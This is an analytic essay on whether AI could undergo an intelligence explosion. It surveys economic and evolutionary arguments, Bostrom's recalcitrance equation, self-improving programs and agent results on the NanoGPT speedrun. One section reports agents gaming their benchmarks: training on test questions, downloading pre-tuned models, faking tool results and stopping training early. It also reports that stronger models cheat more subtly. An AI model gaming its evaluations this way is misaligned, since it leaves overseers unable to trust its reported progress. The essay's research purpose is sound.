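Hanson defended what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases without imagining its details. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning this year's trips. Hanson used the changes between his growth modes and the arrival of animal brains as his similar cases, and inferred that the next such change would take a few years at most.

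Yudkowsky objected that a trend continues only while its causes stay the same. He cited the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment depended on central bank policy and shifted when that policy changed. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, computing power doubled at a regular pace while human engineers designed the chips, and there is no reason to expect the same pace from designers who think a million times faster. He also complained that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the history of computer chips, Hanson from farming and industry, and someone online from past beliefs that a new world was coming, all of which had proved false.

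Hanson answered that new theories are too easy to invent, and he wanted to see them work on familiar cases before anyone applied them to a distant future. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's model, because nobody had measured its quantities and Yudkowsky conceded that it made only vague, qualitative predictions. Yudkowsky's criticism is also fair, because the outside view provides no rule for choosing between economic history and evolution, and in this case the choice determines the answer.

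Hanson and Yudkowsky also imagined different kinds of AI. Hanson's main example was software copies of scanned human brains, which would add workers of ordinary intelligence, much as in the Jones model. Yudkowsky expected far more from minds that were larger, faster or, above all, better designed, since no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one person. He wrote that Hanson's model implied low returns on such improvements. Hanson replied that a modeller can leave out a factor without thinking it negligible.

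The other main dispute was over whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. Even if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country need not pull steadily further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. At the time of Yudkowsky's paper, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees, which had no way to acquire their genes.

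A single AI project would have a similar advantage if its improvements were useless to other systems, or if it kept them secret. A seven-day lead could then become decisive if the last stage of improvement was fast enough. But if AI systems were alike, a developer could earn more by selling an improvement to everyone, as a novelist sells a book, than by keeping it, and competitors would stay close together. An AI would also have little reason to improve itself without outside help if it could improve faster by earning money and buying what others had made.

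Current AI has features of both pictures. The leading language models share a basic design, and ideas spread through papers and departing staff, as Hanson's view would suggest. Yudkowsky's view is supported by the small number of leading laboratories and how little they publish about their work. He also argued that very large returns on self-improvement would produce a single winner under almost any conditions. To that extent, who wins depends on the size of those returns, as does the speed of improvement.

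### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In symbols, dI/dt = O/Q. (Bostrom's readers usually write recalcitrance as R, which elsewhere stands for the reproduction number.)

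Suppose people always contribute 1 unit of effort and the system itself contributes I, so the total is O = 1 + I. The calculation starts at I = 1, when the two contributions are equal. If recalcitrance is constant, the speed is proportional to 1 + I, and growth soon becomes exponential. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to I, the speed is proportional to I(1 + I). This behaves like the p = 2 case once I is large, so I becomes infinite at a finite date.

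Bostrom thought recalcitrance might fall in this way because of progress in hardware and software. A summary of a later critique on the Effective Altruism Forum explains that he supposed a system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months under constant human effort. Each period's gain is then proportional to I, so the effort needed for each unit of gain is inversely proportional to I.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the results of Bostrom's model: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and is infinite at month 18. One can reproduce these figures from the assumptions above. With t in months, the solution is

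I(t) = u/(1 − u), where u = 2^(t/18 − 1)

If recalcitrance is constant and the initial speed is the same, I(t) = 2^(1 + t/18) − 1. The last column of the table shows the result if recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I.

| Months | Falling recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 17 | 25 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
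| 18 | Infinite | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 60 | | 19 | 4.3 |
| 120 | | 202 | 7.0 |

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) objects to Bostrom's argument on the grounds that recalcitrance could rise with intelligence. If effort and recalcitrance both grow in proportion to intelligence, they cancel out, and intelligence eventually rises by the same amount each year. Recalcitrance could rise this way if a system finds the easy improvements first. Benthall's claim that Bostrom never mentions this possibility seems too strong, because Thorstad notes that Bostrom accepts that improvements to emulated brains may soon meet diminishing returns.

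The equation restates the familiar growth equation, with p = 1 − q in the long run if recalcitrance is proportional to I^q. But recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, while economists who argue that ideas are getting harder to find usually measure the effort needed for one more per cent. The two can move in opposite directions. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold, but the effort per additional transistor fell more than 100,000-fold, because the last doubling added about three million times as many transistors as the first. If doubling the effort doubles the pace, accounting for the growth in research effort lowers p for chips only from 2 to about 1.8. The weak point in Bostrom's argument is therefore the step from hardware to intelligence.

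Benthall also tried to show that recalcitrance must become high for one essential skill, prediction. In his model an agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and updates it with Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the agent sees the data D. The agent can improve by computing the rule more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its prior, because any good reason to change its beliefs would have to come from data. Better data would help without any obvious limit, but the agent has to get them from the world. Benthall concludes that software changes alone cannot sustain an explosion, and that policy should pay more attention to who controls data.

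Benthall's argument shows that limits exist, but not that they are near. Exact Bayesian calculation is impossibly slow for most realistic problems, so practical systems approximate it, and nobody knows how much better the approximations could become. AI laboratories also keep buying chips and collecting data, which Benthall's isolated agent cannot do. He does not regard his argument as decisive.

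### From intelligence to design ability

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis, which supplies the link from intelligence to design ability that Good had left out. He thought a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to a gain well above 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, who helped create the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance, even though Chalmers considered the difference in their design abilities relatively small.

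Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show whether returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also argues that using the example this way confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the first computers had no obvious ability to design anything. Chalmers had already suggested that denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument.

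François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always an ability to deal with particular situations, and that a person's achievements depend as much on circumstances and civilisation's accumulated knowledge as on the brain. He concluded that a better brain in the same circumstances would soon reach the limits they impose. He added that science already improves itself, since its discoveries provide tools for further discovery, but he believed it advances at a roughly constant pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

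Yudkowsky had made a similar observation about science four years earlier, when he suspected that each new researcher dilutes the average contribution. But all those researchers had human brains, so the history of science shows the effect of adding people to a civilisation, but not the effect of adding better minds. This answers Chollet's argument from the history of science. His point about circumstances is harder to dismiss, since an AI researcher would also depend on experiments, equipment and other people's results. It applies less to a laboratory that runs thousands of AI researchers, which resembles a civilisation more than a single brain.

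Thorstad first argues that anyone who predicts growth accelerating until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice needs strong evidence, because such growth would be extraordinary. He also argues that ideas get harder to find because of the problems themselves, whoever works on them, so AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty. American regulators, for example, approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Even mildly diminishing returns slow growth substantially over many rounds of improvement.

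The economic models already include this drag, as Thorstad acknowledges, and growth in them can still accelerate if additional AI labour outweighs it. Falling productivity among human drug researchers reflects the drag but not the boost from AI labour, so it cannot show which is larger. Thorstad also asks for evidence that the balance would stay favourable as AI improved by many orders of magnitude, which is a stronger objection because nobody has such evidence.

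His most distinctive objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

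In chess, at least, whether progress is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo rating scale, a 200-point advantage always gives the stronger player an expected score of about 76%, whatever the two ratings are. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Better algorithms can also improve play without more computing power. By Yudkowsky's figures, the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth as much computing power. An AI that improved its own algorithms would rely on gains like this. But chess programs do not design chess programs, so these figures measure the value of better algorithms, not how much each improvement would help produce the next.

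### One evolutionary history

The evolutionary record also has a selection problem. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study how it evolved, so the process may look easier than it was. In an example from Yudkowsky, many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes longer than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on every lock, even if one is normally ten times harder than another. We therefore can't infer much about how difficult a hard step was from how long it took on Earth.

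By the same reasoning, very hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are such a small part of that history that they probably did not include one. The selection problem therefore only slightly weakens the evidence from this period, but the much longer evolution of animals with brains like those of mice or apes could have included extraordinarily unlikely steps.

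Applying the record to AI also requires a link between what is hard for natural selection and what is hard for engineers. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-finished wheel is useless, while engineers can plan a whole wheel before building it. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should find each step towards intelligence easier than evolution did. But they could find the early steps very easy and the later ones only slightly easier than evolution did, in which case progress would slow down where evolution sped up. Yudkowsky would be astonished if that happened, because human brains share most of their structure with chimpanzee brains. His argument applies best to an AI built like a brain. Machines have not followed evolution's order, since chess programs surpassed people at chess without acquiring most of the abilities of a mouse.

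Human evolution is only one case, but it is enough to show that large gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially larger brains, and that a process without foresight can produce a mind capable of science. Researchers can't use it to find a value for p, because they don't know how strong selection for intelligence was at each stage or how much intelligence each stage added. It also lacks the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement, because no ape or early human redesigned its own brain.

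## Self-improving programs as working examples

Some computer programs rewrite themselves or the tools that built them. They do this on a small scale, so their developers can record each round of changes and see why the gains stopped.

A compiler, which translates the code people write (source code) into instructions for a processor, is a simple example. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. Suppose they add rules to its source code that make every translated program run 20% faster. The old compiler translates this source code into version 1, which contains the new rules but still runs slowly because the old rules produced its instructions. Version 1 translates the same source code into version 2, which runs 20% faster. Version 2 then translates it into version 3, which is identical to version 2. The standard build of GCC, a widely used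 free compiler, runs these three rounds and compares the last two results, because any difference between them means something is broken.

When an optimizing compiler compiles itself, only the first round brings a gain, because the faster compiler still applies the same rules. Mathematicians call this state, where further rounds change nothing, a fixed point. Further gains require people to write better rules, and a faster compiler hardly helps them do that. In the fully automated Jones model, by contrast, more efficient software means more automated researchers looking for improvements.

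### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, a program meant to improve its own rules. These rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. They could act on one another as well as on the problem, so the program could create new heuristics, test them and drop the bad ones. Lenat used it to design a fleet that won the 1981 national championship of a space-battle game, and he won again the next year after the game's rules changed. He had guided the program throughout, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

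A flaw in how EURISKO rated heuristics let one new heuristic earn a top rating just by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for useful discoveries. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that such a program works only while small changes to its code often produce something meaningful. Small changes to the code for simple mathematical ideas often did, but Lenat had to redesign the programming language by hand before the same was true of heuristics. He came to think that programs needed far more general knowledge, and turned to Cyc, a project in which people wrote that knowledge down.

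In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design, the Gödel machine. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving mathematically that the change would be an improvement. If its assumptions about the world were right, it would never accept a harmful change. But proving that a change to a complex program will help in an uncertain world is usually infeasible. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey essay, calls the design a beautiful idea that cannot be built. Nobody has made a version that does useful work.

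### Better software around a frozen model

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, replaces the proof with a test. It starts as an agent that repairs software, made up of a language model and its scaffolding, the code that gives the model instructions and tools. In each round, an agent rewrites part of its own scaffolding, and the new version tries to fix real faults from the SWE-bench benchmark. The system keeps working versions in an archive, and later rounds can start from any of them, so a change that looks poor at first can still lead to a good one. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model stayed the same.

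The developers also tested a version in which the original agent made every change. That version ended with a lower score, so part of the gain came from improved agents making better improvements.

Scaffolding can only help a model use the abilities it already has. The 2026 LIFE-HARNESS study examined thousands of failed attempts by agents and found that faulty reasoning was the smallest category. Most failures came from badly formed commands, outdated assumptions about other software, and clutter that built up during long tasks. Repairs developed with one small model also helped 17 others. But the number of such faults is limited, and stronger models seem to be less affected by them. HarnessX, which also evolves scaffolding, raised scores by 14.5% on average, with the largest gains where the original model was weakest. These gains were measured on the same tasks used to find the changes,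 so they could be smaller on new tasks.

A self-improving program can raise its limit by training its model as well as changing its scaffolding. In a system called SIA, an AI reviewer reads each attempt and decides whether to change the scaffolding or train the model further. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, scores on a task of classifying Chinese legal texts levelled off at 50% when SIA changed only the scaffolding, and reached 70% when it also trained the model.

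### Changes to how the next model is trained

A laboratory can also use AI to improve the code that trains its next model. In AlphaEvolve (2025), Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each change, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. Google reported that this sped up an important kernel, a piece of low-level code used in training Gemini, by 23%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) also cites a better job-scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

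Because the kernel took up only a small part of training, its speed-up cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google can use the saved time to train a better model for AlphaEvolve, but a 1% saving would hardly change how many improvements that model finds. Each round of self-improvement also takes months because the model has to be retrained.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, uses much shorter rounds. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. In about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those 20 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, and they also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Karpathy did not consider the changes groundbreaking, but said he had missed them when tuning the code by hand.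 The agent itself did not improve between attempts, because the small model it trained could not do research.

A public project with dozens of people and hundreds of agents later improved on Karpathy's first overnight run, and in June 2026 a start-up called Recursive reported stronger results on the same task. According to the company's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), its automated system found training code that matched the overnight run's result in about a quarter less time than the project's best code. The system also slightly beat the project's best code when it started from a much weaker program. These are the company's own figures, and it concedes that the language models inside its system may have already learned many of the techniques in training.

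### The NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Anyone can submit faster code, and each record builds on the last.

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
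| July 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds (Recursive's system) |

The record halved about every two months until January 2025, barely moved for half a year, and then halved again in about eight months. Someone looking only at the first half of 2025 might have concluded that the ideas had run out.

Much of the early progress came from catching up with existing work. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. For most of the first 20, contributors took ideas from existing papers and software. They invented the idea for only one, a training method called Muon. They invented the ideas for a third of the later records. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster in total, adapted ideas 3 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person.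 METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, although one agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

In its July study, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% gain cost $2,500 of human labour. Until about January 2025, when contributors could still copy ideas, the cost was only about $200. It then rose and stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones model, this would put β near zero over that range, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

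The estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on all the records is based on interviews with two contributors about six records, and on a language model's guesses about the rest. It is probably too low, since it leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and discussion.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare this kind of research to picking apples with the help of a robot. The robot works cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

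U = s × e^(−mx − ny) + (1 − s) × e^(−mx)

where s is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on agents. The rates m and n measure how quickly people and agents find apples for each dollar spent. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only people can pick. (Cunningham and Shetty write s as λ, which elsewhere stands for the effect of duplicated effort.)

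In an invented example, agents can reach only the low apples, which make up 40% of the total. For each $1,000, people find about 2% of all the apples that remain (m = 0.02), and agents find about 20% of the low apples that remain (n = 0.2). The table shows the share picked.

| Budget | Agents only | People only | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $9,000 | 33% | 16% | 33% |
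| $25,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $100,000 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

Agents do better at first, but people overtake them at a budget of about $25,000. A laboratory gets the most for its money by spending the first $9,000 on agents and the rest on people. The third of the apples that agents pick would have cost about $20,000 for people to pick, so using agents saves about $11,000. This is a one-time saving that stays the same whether the whole budget is $20,000 or $20 million.

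The model therefore predicts a one-time jump followed by progress at the old human pace. Running the same agent again brings little, because it has already made the improvements it can find. A more capable agent brings another jump. If laboratories release new AI models often enough, the jumps could blend into a smooth curve. An agent should also find more improvements in code that only people have worked on than in code that other agents have already searched.

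Cunningham and Shetty also describe a self-improving version, in which every apple makes the next robot taller. Suppose each extra unit of height brings three more apples within reach, and each apple adds 0.4 units to the next robot's height. Every gain in height leads to another 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times as large, so gains grow without human help. If the apples higher up are sparser, at two per unit of height, each gain is 0.8 times the last, so gains fade. This ratio is a reproduction number, and it depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach.

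### Agents in the contest

METR's July study, partly inspired by the apple-picking model, measures an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. In the example above, it is about $25,000. METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on the 78th record of 85.56 seconds, then reran their solutions to check them.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished in the repeat runs. Training times vary slightly by chance, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep a lucky one. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. This is less than Cunningham and Shetty's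 loose estimates of the agents' reach, which were about a week in one place and a month in another.

The horizons depend heavily on the uncertain cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for a 1% gain, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The agents also started from code that already included an agent's work. They probably ran more experiments than they needed, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons much, because the agents' progress had slowed sharply.

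A month later, newer models got much further in a different version of the contest. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models. The agents could change how the small language model learns but not its design, and they were scored on the number of training steps it needed to reach the target. They had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600.

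| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

These are each model's best runs, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. But the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far larger, which fits the prediction that more capable agents reach higher branches.

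The effect of the starting point is also consistent with this. In May, Prime Intellect let GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on this version for two weeks with access to other contributors' code. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and that Opus 4.7 reached 2,930. In August, without that code, GPT-5.5 did not come close to 2,990. But the May agents also used far more computing time, so the starting point may explain only part of the difference.

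Fable 5's run fits the model less well. It made half of its gain on the first day and the other half over the following week or so, so progress slowed but didn't stop. In the equation, picking one apple has no effect on the others. But in Prime Intellect's runs, changes that had failed earlier sometimes worked after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. If improvements often depend on one another in this way, picking some apples brings others within reach, and agents could improve more than the model predicts.

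### From a contest to a laboratory

The contest suits automated search unusually well because one number measures success and a training run now takes less than two minutes. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one of them said that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". A laboratory, by contrast, may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether a change works in its largest models. The contest therefore provides little evidence about how much a shortage of computing power would slow agents down. It is a better guide to work that laboratories can test quickly.

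Agents seem to do much worse when the goal is broader. In PostTrainBench, they have a limited time to turn a partly trained language model into a useful one. The best agents fell well short of models tuned by professional teams, but they beat human experts on the one subtask with an entirely clear score. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, frontier systems had a day to build a working agent. Only 5 of 39 configurations produced an agent that beat a simple one made by a human engineer.

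Even a clear score is useful only if agents cannot raise it without doing the task. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions or downloaded a model that someone else had already tuned. The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs contain faked tool results, and its developers left the final checking to humans. METR's agents found tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target. EURISKO had an earlier version of this problem, a heuristic that credited itself with other rules' discoveries. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stronger models cheat more often and more subtly, so a laboratory that automates its research would need better checks as its agents improve.

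For self-improvement, the changes also have to work in the large models that do the research. Muon cut the contest's training time by 21% in October 2024, and developers have since used it to train models thousands of times larger, including Kimi K2. The contest's maintainer judged that he could accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, but he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models. Agents could keep breaking records with changes like these without making the next generation of agents noticeably better. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and could not tell whether the cause was the contest or a real limit of the models.

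## What the capability variable measures

An equation for recursive self-improvement needs a number for AI capability, which has no natural unit. Two researchers can agree that one model is better than another, yet choose scales that imply very different rates of improvement. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun can agree on how large an improvement is because they measure progress in seconds.

### Chess ratings

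In the standard model of chess results, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that each 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If one ignores draws, a player with a lead of d points wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year.

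| Year | Lead in rating | Odds of winning | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially at 78% a year, and the probability of winning levels off.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works much like a chess rating, with benchmarks as the opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

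1/(1 + e^(−α(E − D)))

where E is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. A model scores 50% when E equals D. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test.

The formula depends only on the difference between E and D, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the paper's scale and scores about 150 on the one Epoch AI uses now. A percentage change in the ECI is therefore meaningless, but an elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining capability as C = e^ECI, so each extra ECI point multiplies C by about 2.7.

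Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. C has therefore grown exponentially, by a factor of about 1.2 million a year. On the paper's original scale, the score has risen by about 0.69 units a year since spring 2024, which makes the same progress a doubling of C every year. Neither factor measures how much better AI has become. On both scales, growth in C speeds up only if the annual gain in score rises.

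The choice of unit also doesn't affect the condition for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises C by about 6.5%. If Epoch AI divided every score by ten, that figure would fall to 0.65%, but each 1% rise in C would represent ten times as much improvement and raise research effort by ten times as much. The strength of the loop is the product of these two effects, so it would stay the same.

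Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that this is true only by assumption. The formula's S-shaped curve determines how much capability separates a score of 27% from one of 50%, and other curves can fit the data equally well. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn steady progress into acceleration without changing the models' ranking.

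Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024, when the ECI began rising about twice as fast. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks suited the new models, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's time horizon also began growing faster in 2024, at about the point where models moved from its very short tasks to its longer ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, but if he is right, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement is not independent evidence of a speed-up.

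### What a change of scale can alter

If A grows as a double exponential, e^(e^t), its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly. The same progress is therefore super-exponential, exponential or linear, depending on the scale used to measure it.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that a singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. He calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A and log A are similar, for example. If A becomes infinite in year 10, log A must also become infinite in year 10, because changing the scale relabels the levels without moving the dates. The integral test for a finite date therefore gives the same result for both.

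The growth exponent is less robust. If a researcher replaces A with its square, an exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.1, and replacing A with its square root gives 1.4. In general, replacing A with A^m, where m is positive, changes the exponent to 1 + (p − 1)/m, which stays on the same side of 1. Taking logarithms can move it across. Suppose A starts at 1 and follows

dA/dt = 0.5A^1.2

so that it becomes infinite in year 10. If B = log A, then

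dB/dt = 0.5e^(0.2B)

and the elasticity of dB/dt with respect to B is 0.2B. When A is 10, this is only 0.46, so a researcher who measured B would conclude that growth was slowing in percentage terms. The elasticity passes 1 only when A reaches about 148, in year 6.3. A colleague who measured A would have found an exponent of 1.2 from the start.

Ord's result therefore applies to conclusions about whether capability becomes infinite, which hardly anyone expects, but not to measured exponents, which can still change with the scale. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting when AI will first do a specific task, such as training its own successor without help, because that date doesn't depend on the scale.

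### Infinities that come from the measure

Some measures reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One is mean time between failures, which engineers often use to rate machines. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right, and this share rises by two percentage points a year. After five years the system makes no errors, so its mean time between failures is infinite, even though its accuracy rose at a constant rate.

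| Year | Tasks done correctly | Tasks per failure, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 2.5 | 95% | 20 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 4.9 | 99.8% | 500 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column follows the growth equation with p = 2, the exponent of the 1960 population forecast. But in year 5 the system merely stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind. Ord's result does not apply here because the two measures are not similar. Reliability cannot go above 100%, while the number of tasks per failure has no upper limit.

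Ord calls such cases *coordinate singularities*, a term from physics. When Karl Schwarzschild described a black hole mathematically in 1916, his equations had a singularity at its outer boundary, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remained whatever coordinates they used.

METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the task length at which AI systems succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI. As the horizon goes to infinity, the success rate approaches 100% at every task length. According to Ord, an infinite horizon would mean only that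 the system could do the kinds of tasks in the test, however long, without failing. It might still learn slowly from few examples, lack creativity or be unable to keep learning on the job.

An infinite horizon would also be unlikely to set off an explosion. By Ord's theorem, singular growth requires successive rounds of improvement to take less and less time. The horizon measures how long a task a system can complete, not how fast it works, so a longer horizon does not necessarily shorten the rounds.

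In 2026 METR had few tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passed every task, a simple fit of the curve would give no finite horizon, so the measure could reach infinity just because the test contained no harder tasks.

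Lewis also uses these figures to question whether capability is proportional to the horizon. If it were, the 426 minutes gained between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings. He thinks the logarithm is closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder. The measured horizon also depends on whom METR times, since its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code.

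Ho and colleagues found that the ECI predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). So the two measures are compatible, even though the ECI rises in a straight line and the horizon rises exponentially. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. A modeller who uses the horizon as the capability variable is therefore using something close to an exponential of the ECI.

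### Efficiency, labour and capability

The fully automated Jones model avoids most of these difficulties because its variable is algorithmic efficiency, which has a clear unit. However, greater efficiency in this model gives a laboratory more AI labour but does not make the AI more capable, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

Comparing extra labour with extra capability requires an exchange rate between quantity and quality. Cunningham and colleagues suggest writing effective AI labour as

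K × C^γ

where K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C is again e^ECI, and γ (gamma) sets the value of capability relative to numbers. From a 2023 Epoch AI study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, they infer a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point is then worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies.

If an improvement doubles the efficiency of both training and running models, a laboratory can run twice as many copies of its current model or train a better one with the same computing power. By the figures above, the better model gains about 4.5 ECI points, which are worth two to four times as many copies. This supports Ord's suggestion that models of efficiency alone give a lower bound.

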